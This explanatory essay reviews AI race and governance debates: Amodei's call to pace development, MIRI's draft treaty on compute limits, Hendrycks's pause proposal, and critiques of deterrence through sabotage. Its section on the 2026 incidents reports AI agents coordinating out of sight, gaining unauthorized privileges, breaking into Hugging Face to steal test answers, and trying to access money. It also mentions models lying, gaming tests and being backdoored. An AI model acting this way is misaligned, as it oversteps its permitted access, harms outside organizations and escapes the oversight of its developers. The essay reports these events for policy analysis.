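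They also propose rules for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. An agent would have to take reasonable care not to harm the public, avoid lying, and be loyal to its user, roughly as a lawyer is to a client. Each agent would carry an identifier linking it to a legal entity with people behind it, so that anyone it harmed would know whom to sue. To keep politics stable as machines take over jobs, governments could give every citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, to use or rent out.

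None of this requires a country to be the only one with advanced AI. A state can build better drones and run a more productive economy while its rivals keep their nuclear deterrents, so they have little reason to sabotage it. The rules for agents would hardly concern them. Katzke and Futerman similarly distinguish a general technological lead, which they consider the dominant aim of American policy, from a race to superintelligence.

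The line is much less clear for chips and factories. A chip plant that protects the United States against a war over Taiwan can also supply chips for a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, yet they want to protect what they call the West's "decisive" advantage in chips. They also say that superintelligence might design a complete missile defense, but that how fast a country could build it might depend on the industry it already had. The factories they recommend would therefore help a state turn a breakthrough into dominance before its rivals could respond.

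Rivals would need a way to tell ordinary competition from a bid for monopoly. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI because of its enormous datacenters, although they concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. A more immediate difficulty by 2026 was that the companies selling AI models to the public were also using them to build the next generation, so a commercial business and an early recursion could look much the same from outside.

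### Amodei's change from 2024 to 2026

For more than a year after "Machines of Loving Grace," Amodei and his company continued to argue for a lead in AI. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal op-ed by Amodei and the former White House official Matt Pottinger, urged the incoming administration to secure a "historic advantage" for the free world. In December 2025, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the biggest controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also faulted the Biden administration for acting too slowly. In a 2026 paper, Anthropic set out two scenarios for 2028 and argued that democracies already had a strong position and mainly had to avoid squandering it.

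Pressure to slow down was growing inside AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) came out in favor of slowing down that September, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had worked together to attack another company. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

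Amodei had opposed a slowdown in 2023 because he did not see what researchers would do with the extra time. Models were so limited then that studying them for signs of deception seemed to him like studying human psychology in bacteria. In 2026, models could act on their own and sometimes misbehaved in revealing ways, so he thought another year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments helping where the law impeded such agreements. Finally, the United States would try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training, and that coordination would let companies slow down without giving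 up the American lead.

The change is smaller than it first appears, because the race-to-win strategy always required the leader to use its advantage at some point to make AI safe, and Amodei had decided that this point had arrived. His views on rivals have changed more. In 2024 he wanted overwhelming military strength against them. Two years later he also wanted agreements with them, and he welcomed a hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

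In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits were very large, and that building it safely was possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the pace of development, including one to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

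Amodei's speed limit and the main red line in the center's 2025 strategy both aim to prevent an uncontrolled recursion. Amodei would enforce his limit through domestic legislation, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues relied on the fear of sabotage by rivals. Amodei described Anthropic's "race to the top" as setting an example that competitors would copy, and denied that it meant building safe AI faster than others could build unsafe AI. He acknowledged that the example had more influence when Anthropic was ahead, and that being ahead sped up the whole field.

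The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably to the September essay, but others attacked it. Leavy (2026) used the race-to-win argument against Amodei in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and doubted that the industry should police itself. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader objected that China was unlikely to negotiate with someone who called it a "grave danger."

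In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but questions what it would gain from a lead. A slightly better model would not obviously bring military domination, because factories, energy and alliances also matter. He asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. The case for racing depends on AI being strong enough to overwhelm every rival and still obedient to its owner.

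The size of the lead also affects how long the United States could slow AI development. The newsletter essay *America First* argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model and raises the question of whether it could therefore slow down alone. Supporters of export controls have trouble dismissing the idea, because the better the controls work, the longer America can slow down without losing its lead. But if the United States were a year ahead and China kept its pace, four to six delays of 60 to 90 days each would use up the lead. Any longer slowdown would require China to slow down too.

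## The case for stopping frontier training, which the center's director now makes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the United States and China to halt frontier AI development rather than just slow it. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked on the dangers of superhuman AI for about two decades. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, its researchers favored having governments build an "off switch," the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and then use it to halt frontier development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

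MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the treaty, since governments already strictly regulate dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will solve alignment in time, because developers have not yet solved easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into answering forbidden requests, and models still lie and exploit flaws in their tests despite developers' efforts to prevent this. Some companies hope to have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may not be good enough at it, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. They concede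 that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble.

They also don't want to wait for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can predict the size at which a model becomes dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones.

### What the treaty would ban

The draft limits the number of computing operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

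| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | no approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | banned |

The ceiling of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it, including China's DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times as much computing. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a margin in case training methods become more efficient.

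Governments would also have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility within 120 days. The chip limit works by making secret training slow. A run of *C* operations on *n* chips, each performing *r* operations per second, takes a time *t*:

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *r*)

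An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen of them at full speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach the ceiling. A developer who stayed under the chip limit would therefore have to hide the training run for years to produce one model that broke the ban.

This protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Progress can also come in jumps: the transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have brought roughly two years' worth at once. The treaty would therefore ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that without the ban, dangerous training would eventually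 become possible on consumer computers. Governments might not be able to monitor those computers, and Scher and colleagues think they should not.

### Inspectors and violators

The United States and China would form a council to run the treaty, and could admit other countries later. A technical body would track chips and propose changes to the limits. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site and agree in writing before any training run that needs approval could begin. Each government would also keep using its own satellites and spies. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce the research ban. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research.

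The inspection provision looks weak because the council must approve inspections of suspected violations, and both members must consent to its decisions. As drafted, either country could seemingly block an inspection of its own facilities, although refusing would alarm the other side.

Violators would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. If these measures failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a violator's project. Members would not have to prove a developer's motives, because the treaty presumes that any unauthorized development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

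The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years and experts agreed on which methods worked. They admit that the world would forgo useful AI in the meantime, that the United States would give up its lead, and that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign an agreement.

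### The objection in the 2025 strategy

In their 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues considered a voluntary moratorium on AI development and rejected it. In the version they describe, countries stop either at once or when tests find a hazardous ability, such as hacking. But armed forces want those abilities, so finding one would give them a reason to continue. A treaty would not help if neither side could check on the other, because each would suspect the other of secret work and carry on with its own. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that without a threat of force, states would break the agreement and some would start an intelligence recursion.

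MIRI's draft has much of what they found missing. It includes inspections, and members could ultimately disable a violator's project. Scher and colleagues note that gathering chips in registered facilities would make the chips easier to disable, which would strengthen deterrence. A limit on computing also avoids part of the military problem because it applies before anyone has trained the model, so no government has to give up a weapon it already knows will work.

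Explaining why governments would sign is harder. Scher and colleagues think leaders would act if they understood the risk of extinction, whereas deterrence by sabotage also works on leaders who dismiss that risk, as long as they fear a rival's superintelligence. MIRI's researchers partly answer this by arguing that a government might also support a halt because it would reduce the danger of war, mass unemployment and misuse. Those reasons seem less likely to persuade a government to accept foreign inspectors and a halt lasting decades.

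MIRI's researchers also propose a different route to inspections. They would start with small steps to build trust, instead of with threats of sabotage, and gradually work up to the full treaty.

### The incidents of 2026

In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills began leaving messages for one another across separate test environments. According to the Center for AI Safety, this seems to have started when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed, and the model tried to request it from other models. Some agents then gained administrative privileges on company systems and made changes that caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI revoked the privileges and removed the messaging system, but the agents built another within days. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Records of their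 reasoning suggest that some recognized they were going beyond the test's intended scope.

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that nobody had instructed the agents to do this, and that they were on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed. Anthropic then investigated its own models and found that several had hacked into three organizations, in one case as early as April. One model had tried to access money without permission. Meta later reported similar discoveries.

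The damage appears to have been limited. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards for the tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how the models would have behaved in ordinary use. They are much better evidence that leading developers could not reliably contain their systems or notice when containment had failed.

The Center for AI Safety argued that it would take years to make computers secure enough to contain advanced AI, and that many more escapes might follow unless companies slowed down. At a security conference in August, OpenAI's Michael Dalton called instead for faster work on defense. Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development. Two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had proposed a narrower measure, the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend work on models that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk."

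On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. In a post, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced the post nine days later, when it had 172 million views. PBS reported that he also accused the companies of caring more about beating competitors than about safety. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reported that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for the company.

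Public attention to AI risk then surged, and company heads added to it by calling for a slowdown, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) told the center's readers in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. But much of the unease was older. In a survey published in June, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) includes a photograph of a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on July 11, five days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

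### Hendrycks's call for a pause

On November 18, 2026, hours after he stopped advising AI companies, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He was speaking at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, on a panel that Constantin (2026) describes in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. His pause would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and use the time to make those models more reliable, fix security flaws and help patch critical infrastructure.

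These exemptions would preserve much of the industry's current revenue. Hendrycks also said that the frontier labs, apart from Google, had few people working on healthcare. This weakens the objection that a pause would delay cures, but medical researchers outside the labs can also use a general model.

Hendrycks said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so the country now needed "a more blunt intervention." The history of SB 1047 partly supports him, since OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill before Governor Newsom vetoed it. But California did later adopt AI transparency requirements, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was challenging in court in 2026.

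Companies that fought safety plans and audits would presumably fight a pause even harder, but Hendrycks thought the politics had changed. He said the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and that politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly. He expected 2027 to be an interesting year for regulation.

He had been more cautious eight days earlier. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), he and a colleague wrote that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results. In a poll they cited, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot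 measures, but that the Democrats' large victory made strong AI legislation much more likely.

The votes against data centers are also uncertain evidence of support for a pause. Much of the opposition concerned electricity bills, noise and water. Humans First, the conservative group that coordinated 142 protests in July, wanted each community to decide for itself and did not support even a statewide ban. Hendrycks had a real political opening to argue for a pause, but voters had not yet endorsed one.

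The center also attacked Anthropic on the day of the panel, shortly before the company went public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the center led the effort, which gathered more than 1,000 signatures. Soares signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. The statement does not mention a pause, so the signatures are not evidence of support for one.

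### The surveillance objection

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, told the DealBook panel that a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state." He also said that current models already counted as AGI, so he was not arguing that advanced AI was far away.

Scher and colleagues had answered a similar objection a year earlier. They accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but think continuing the race is more likely to end in authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than any government has had. Scher and colleagues add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and shared international control would reduce the risk of abuse.

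The answer is most convincing to people who expect superintelligence soon, since those who think it is decades away would be accepting the surveillance for much less benefit.

How much surveillance a pause needs also depends on how long it lasts. At first, officials would mainly have to watch the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, and intelligence agencies probably know where most of the big datacenters are. But if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a run that once took 100,000 chips would need only about 15 of the same chips after eight years. Officials would then have to watch clusters even smaller than those covered by MIRI's treaty.

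Under an indefinite pause, governments therefore have to decide whether to let researchers keep improving their methods. If they do, they eventually have to monitor much more hardware, as Hodak feared, or let the pause fail. If they ban the research, they can leave small computers alone, but they have to keep track of what researchers are working on.

Hendrycks's exemption for existing models makes the choice more urgent. The center's newsletter noted that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research. If their current models can do much of that work, the companies could keep using them to find better training methods during a pause on large runs. Scher and colleagues warned that once such models exist, governments have to control their use as well as new training.

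### How far Hendrycks changed his position

Hendrycks's recommendations to Washington have changed much more than his aims. In the 2025 strategy, he and his co-authors already hoped to postpone superintelligence for years. They ruled out a voluntary moratorium, but a government-enforced pause would be mandatory for companies. His complaint that companies blocked weaker rules also fits his earlier view that they would not restrain themselves.

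The change in timing is larger, because the 2025 strategy set its main red line at a recursion and allowed ordinary training until then. The timing changed partly because a recursion looked much closer in late 2026 than in early 2025. But the new pause also covers different activity from the old red line, since it would stop a large training run directed by humans but would not by itself stop existing models from doing AI research.

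The larger break with the 2025 strategy is over who has to stop. That strategy relied on rivals to restrain one another and called for the United States to remain competitive. A pause imposed only on American companies would leave China free to continue. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Such a pause would fail the test that Hendrycks and colleagues had set for moratoriums. By December, Amodei was applying a similar test, saying he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026).

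The two governments had begun to talk about AI, though they were still a long way from a treaty with inspectors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that AI came up during Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House in September.

An international pause with inspections would be consistent with most of the 2025 strategy and would bring Hendrycks close to MIRI's position. Even before a treaty existed, Washington could halt its own largest training runs and threaten to sabotage any Chinese run above the same limit. That would keep the pause from giving China the lead, but only while Beijing believed the threat.

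## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone

A government takes a threat seriously if it expects the other side to notice what it is doing, respond, and do enough damage to matter. Critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) doubt that rivals could do all of this. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis draws seven conditions from the study of military deterrence and checks the proposal against them:

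1. a state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. rivals can monitor the red line;
3. rivals can communicate it clearly;
4. they are able to carry out the threat;
5. they are willing to carry it out;
6. the threatened cost is larger than the gain from the unwanted action;
7. the state's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states will not simply accept a rival's unrestricted AI development. But he finds their proposal weak on most of these conditions, and weakest on red lines.

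### Seeing what a rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold, a guest commentator, argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States and China could not observe each other's progress well enough. They can count datacenters and would learn more from tracking chips, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than American frontier models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

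Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts and at many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. China may find it easier to monitor its rival, because American labs have lax security and Chinese firms work closely with their government. Chinese companies do publish many of their models, which outsiders can examine. But if one side sees much more than the other, the threat of sabotage won't restrain both equally.

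Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a real bid that relied on a new model design. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of starting an intelligence recursion in a given year, and a spy agency would detect 90 percent of real recursions but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. The agency would raise a correct alarm in 4.5 percent of years and a false one in 9.5 percent, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong.

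A false alarm in spring 2026 brought the US military close to using force. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, CNN found that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The case did not involve monitoring an AI project, but officials judging a rival's AI progress would have more ambiguous evidence than a ship's cargo.

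Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race itself. That answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but not Arnold's main point, because a threat works badly when the state making it cannot tell whether the other side has complied. If a cautious project is nearly as likely to be sabotaged as a reckless one, its government has little reason to be cautious.

Inspections would be a better answer, but Abecassis considers the argument for them circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections, states may not know when to carry out the threat. They could instead threaten something unrelated to AI until inspectors were let in, which Abecassis compares to blackmail.

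Spies and satellites can find the largest datacenters without a rival's permission. They can show that the rival has the means for a recursion, but it is harder to tell whether one has started. Even OpenAI took days to notice its agents' escape in 2026, and a foreign government would usually know less than the developer.

### Where to draw the line

In 2025 Hendrycks proposed fully autonomous AI research as a red line. Abecassis objected that this was about as late as a state could react. He also doubted that anyone could tell when the line had been crossed, because developers automate research gradually. A developer could use what strategists call salami slicing, automating a little more each month without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to act.

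Drawing the line earlier, based on what models can do, also has problems. Training a model to program better will probably make it better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended that. Developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after the main training run with further training and added software. A rival government would have to judge all of this from a distance.

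Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line, as it seems to with the vague American threat of a nuclear response to cyberattacks. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives another example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later assessment of the debate. Delaney notes that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country would shoot down its drones.

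These examples show that some vagueness about the threshold is tolerable. But a blackout or a drone in Polish airspace is obvious once it happens, even if nobody defined the threshold beforehand, and a recursion may not be. The reply therefore leaves open how a state would know that a rival had crossed the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that a recursion would take months to years, while Abecassis estimates days or weeks. Even if the longer estimate is more likely, it could still be a poor basis for a policy that has to work the first time.

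Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large datacenters. Governments can observe both, although acting so early would delay many benefits of AI. Hendrycks moved in the same direction in November 2026, when he called for a pause on the largest training runs. Outsiders can estimate the size of a training run more easily than the share of research that machines are doing, so his later proposal is a better answer to the complaint about vague red lines than the one he and Khoja gave.

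### Whether sabotage would work for long

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would stop a determined project. They point out that a developer can rebuild a destroyed datacenter, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. A government with enough motivation could put its computers underground.

Abecassis argues that a saboteur who corrupts a training run may gain little, because developers monitor performance closely and can return to an earlier saved version. Computer code can also do physical damage, as when the Stuxnet worm destroyed Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium, but Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware varies in design and has many different operators, and staff could switch off the power when they noticed an attack. Missiles would also have trouble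 hitting enough of the hardware.

In two tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides continued their projects, but more slowly, and he had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. This evidence is only suggestive, because the results of such games depend on the assumptions of the people who design and run them.

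Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI projects are badly exposed now and would be costly to protect. Delaney adds that a saboteur might plant a backdoor in a model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave its owner afraid to use the model for military purposes. This would be cheaper than destroying datacenters, and the damage would be harder to repair. In the extreme case, he thinks a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage enough electronics to set AI back by years, but a state that did this would be starting a nuclear confrontation.

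The critics' other objection, that leads are small, partly undermines this one. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025 and thought it could probably steal American models if it wanted to. With a lead that short, a saboteur could catch up by delaying the leading project six months rather than destroying it, as long as the leader did not do the same in return. A reply posted beneath their article suggests that stealing a model's weights is itself a form of maiming, since it closes the gap between the two countries.

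But the delay has to come early. By the formula that Hendrycks and Khoja's argument implies, a project with a six-month head start and a tenfold speed-up would have a two-year lead after only two months of recursion. A six-month interruption at that point would still leave it a year and a half ahead. Sabotage that only delays a project is therefore a reasonable way to prevent a recursion but does little once one is under way, which makes the problem of detection more serious.

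Delaney later tried to put a number on the whole theory. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together these give about 25 percent:

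0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

The result is sensitive to small changes. If all three chances were 80 percent, the total would be 51 percent, and if they were 50 percent, it would be about 13 percent. The calculation also fits deterrence awkwardly, because the second step requires successful attacks, while a threat that worked perfectly would never lead to one. Delaney recognizes that the United States might choose not to race if it expected to be stopped, but he gives that possibility little weight in his estimate.

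### What a racer stands to lose

Three researchers at the think tank RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected that even if sabotage usually worked, the threat of it would give a state no reason to stop its AI program, because the state would lose the program whether it stopped or was sabotaged.

A simple example shows when this is true. Let winning the race be worth 100, racing cost 10, and halting be worth 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt brings no other penalty, the expected value of racing is:

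100 × (1 − *p*) − 10

If sabotage succeeds 80 percent of the time, the expected value of racing is still 10, so a government that cares only about expected value will race. At 95 percent, the expected value falls to minus 5 and the government stops. Sabotage must therefore succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter this government, which is a demanding standard for methods that nobody has tried against a large AI project.

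The threat is a stronger deterrent if the saboteur can impose a further penalty, for instance by attacking other industries or cutting off trade, or if the racer fears losing control of its own system. In the table, the penalty is 20 whenever sabotage succeeds. If the project survives, the risk of losing control is 30 percent, and the government values a loss of control at minus 100.

| Assumption | Value of racing if sabotage succeeds 80% of the time | If it succeeds 95% of the time |
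|---|---|---|
| No further loss | 10 | −5 |
| Penalty of 20 after sabotage | −6 | −24 |
| 30% risk of losing control, no penalty | −2 | −8 |

The last row shows how the two fears can reinforce each other. Without sabotage, a project with a 30 percent risk of losing control would still be worth 30. Neither that risk nor sabotage with an 80 percent success rate would be enough to stop the project on its own. Together they make racing not worthwhile, which supports the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues that states would be responding to both dangers.

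Abecassis agrees that threatening wider punishment could make up for weak sabotage, but doing so would turn a limited effort to disable a project into a threat against the rest of the country, which he considers far more dangerous. He adds that leaders who dislike risk might stop sooner than these calculations suggest, while leaders who feared that their country was about to lose everything might gamble.

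Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the RAND objection by lowering the standard, arguing that MAIM would still be useful if it slowed a determined racer or forced it to spend heavily on protection. The example gives this argument limited support. If protection doubled the cost of racing to 20 but cut the saboteur's success rate from 80 to 70 percent, racing would still be worth 10. The extra expense deters a state only if the protection works poorly. Their reply is a reasonable case for sabotage as a way to gain time, but it does not show that a state would decide against racing. They also say that in practice no state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected sabotage, but that is the point in dispute.

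So far the example has assumed that a state can halt safely. Suppose instead that if the state halts or loses its project to sabotage, its rival wins, an outcome the state values at minus 100. Racing with an 80 percent chance of sabotage is then worth minus 70, which is still better than halting. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95 percent of the time before halting became the better choice. The threat therefore works poorly if only one country can stop the other, and much better if both can.

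Another way to affect this decision is to make halting less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, for example by writing respect for foreign sovereignty into the instructions that govern its models. Hendrycks and Khoja say states cannot trust such assurances, and Patell and Guest fault them for not considering whether a government could build that trust deliberately.

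They themselves explain why it would be difficult. A country that would face serious consequences for breaking a promise today may face few once AI has made it overwhelmingly powerful, and the leaders who made the promise may have been replaced. They think restraint has a better chance if China is unsure whether an American monopoly is possible at all, because a modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

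### When both sides share the catastrophe

Fear of losing control helped to deter the racer in the table because halting avoided the danger. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to show what happens when halting does not. Two players are already racing to deploy a powerful AI system. The winner takes a prize *V* and pays a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*, and if it is not, both players suffer a catastrophe *D*. In the winner-takes-all case, the expected payoffs are:

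Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Each player wants to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

If the cost is 10, the chance of safety is 70 percent and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, each side will rush to deploy for any prize above about 14. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if the prize is above about 443. Between those values, each side rushes to deploy first even though it expects a loss, because following would be worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region," and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

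A penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. The penalty Tan has in mind is financial. Developers would put up money and forfeit it if they deployed a system without independent safety certification. In the model, a private penalty of 100, applied whenever the system proves unsafe, would raise the prize needed to start a rush from about 14 to 57. Sabotage would also fall on the racer alone, so the model offers some support for MAIM over warning governments about extinction and hoping they stop.

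Tan also shows how confidence in one's own safety work can make a race worse. If one side thinks its system has a 70 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 percent, it has an extra reason to go first, worth a tenth of the harm a catastrophe would do. With the numbers above, that is 100, several times the cost of racing. Such a government wants to win more as its fear of disaster grows. This is very close to the reasoning behind the race-to-win strategy.

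Tan describes a more hopeful model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The results differ largely because the two sides in that model choose before the race begins, whereas each of Tan's players assumes that the other will keep going. Both models leave out much of what makes MAIM difficult, including the chance of attacking by mistake, so neither can show whether it would work. They do suggest that an agreement would be easier to reach before governments believe a race is under way.

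### Whether a state would dare to attack

A state planning sabotage also has to consider how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American threat as evidence that vague red lines work, but the example weakens their case, because the threat deters major cyberattacks on American infrastructure and MAIM requires China to be willing to launch one.

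The RAND critics do not find the threat credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither country could strike hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also warns that a state close to superintelligence might rush to finish, since success would protect it from attack. Each side would watch the other nervously, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

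Mazarr adds that the Cold War standoff was stable because neither side could win by attacking first, a logic that MAIM reverses by relying on pre-emption. Hendrycks and Khoja defend pre-emption as self-defense, arguing that a bid for total dominance is the original act of aggression. This fairly answers the charge that sabotage would be coercive, but it does little to ease fears of escalation, because the sabotaged state will see itself as the victim. Their escalation ladder is a better answer, but its mildest steps are the least likely to stop a project.

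In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over computing that seems harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take such a risk again if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly. A crisis over Taiwan would add to the danger.

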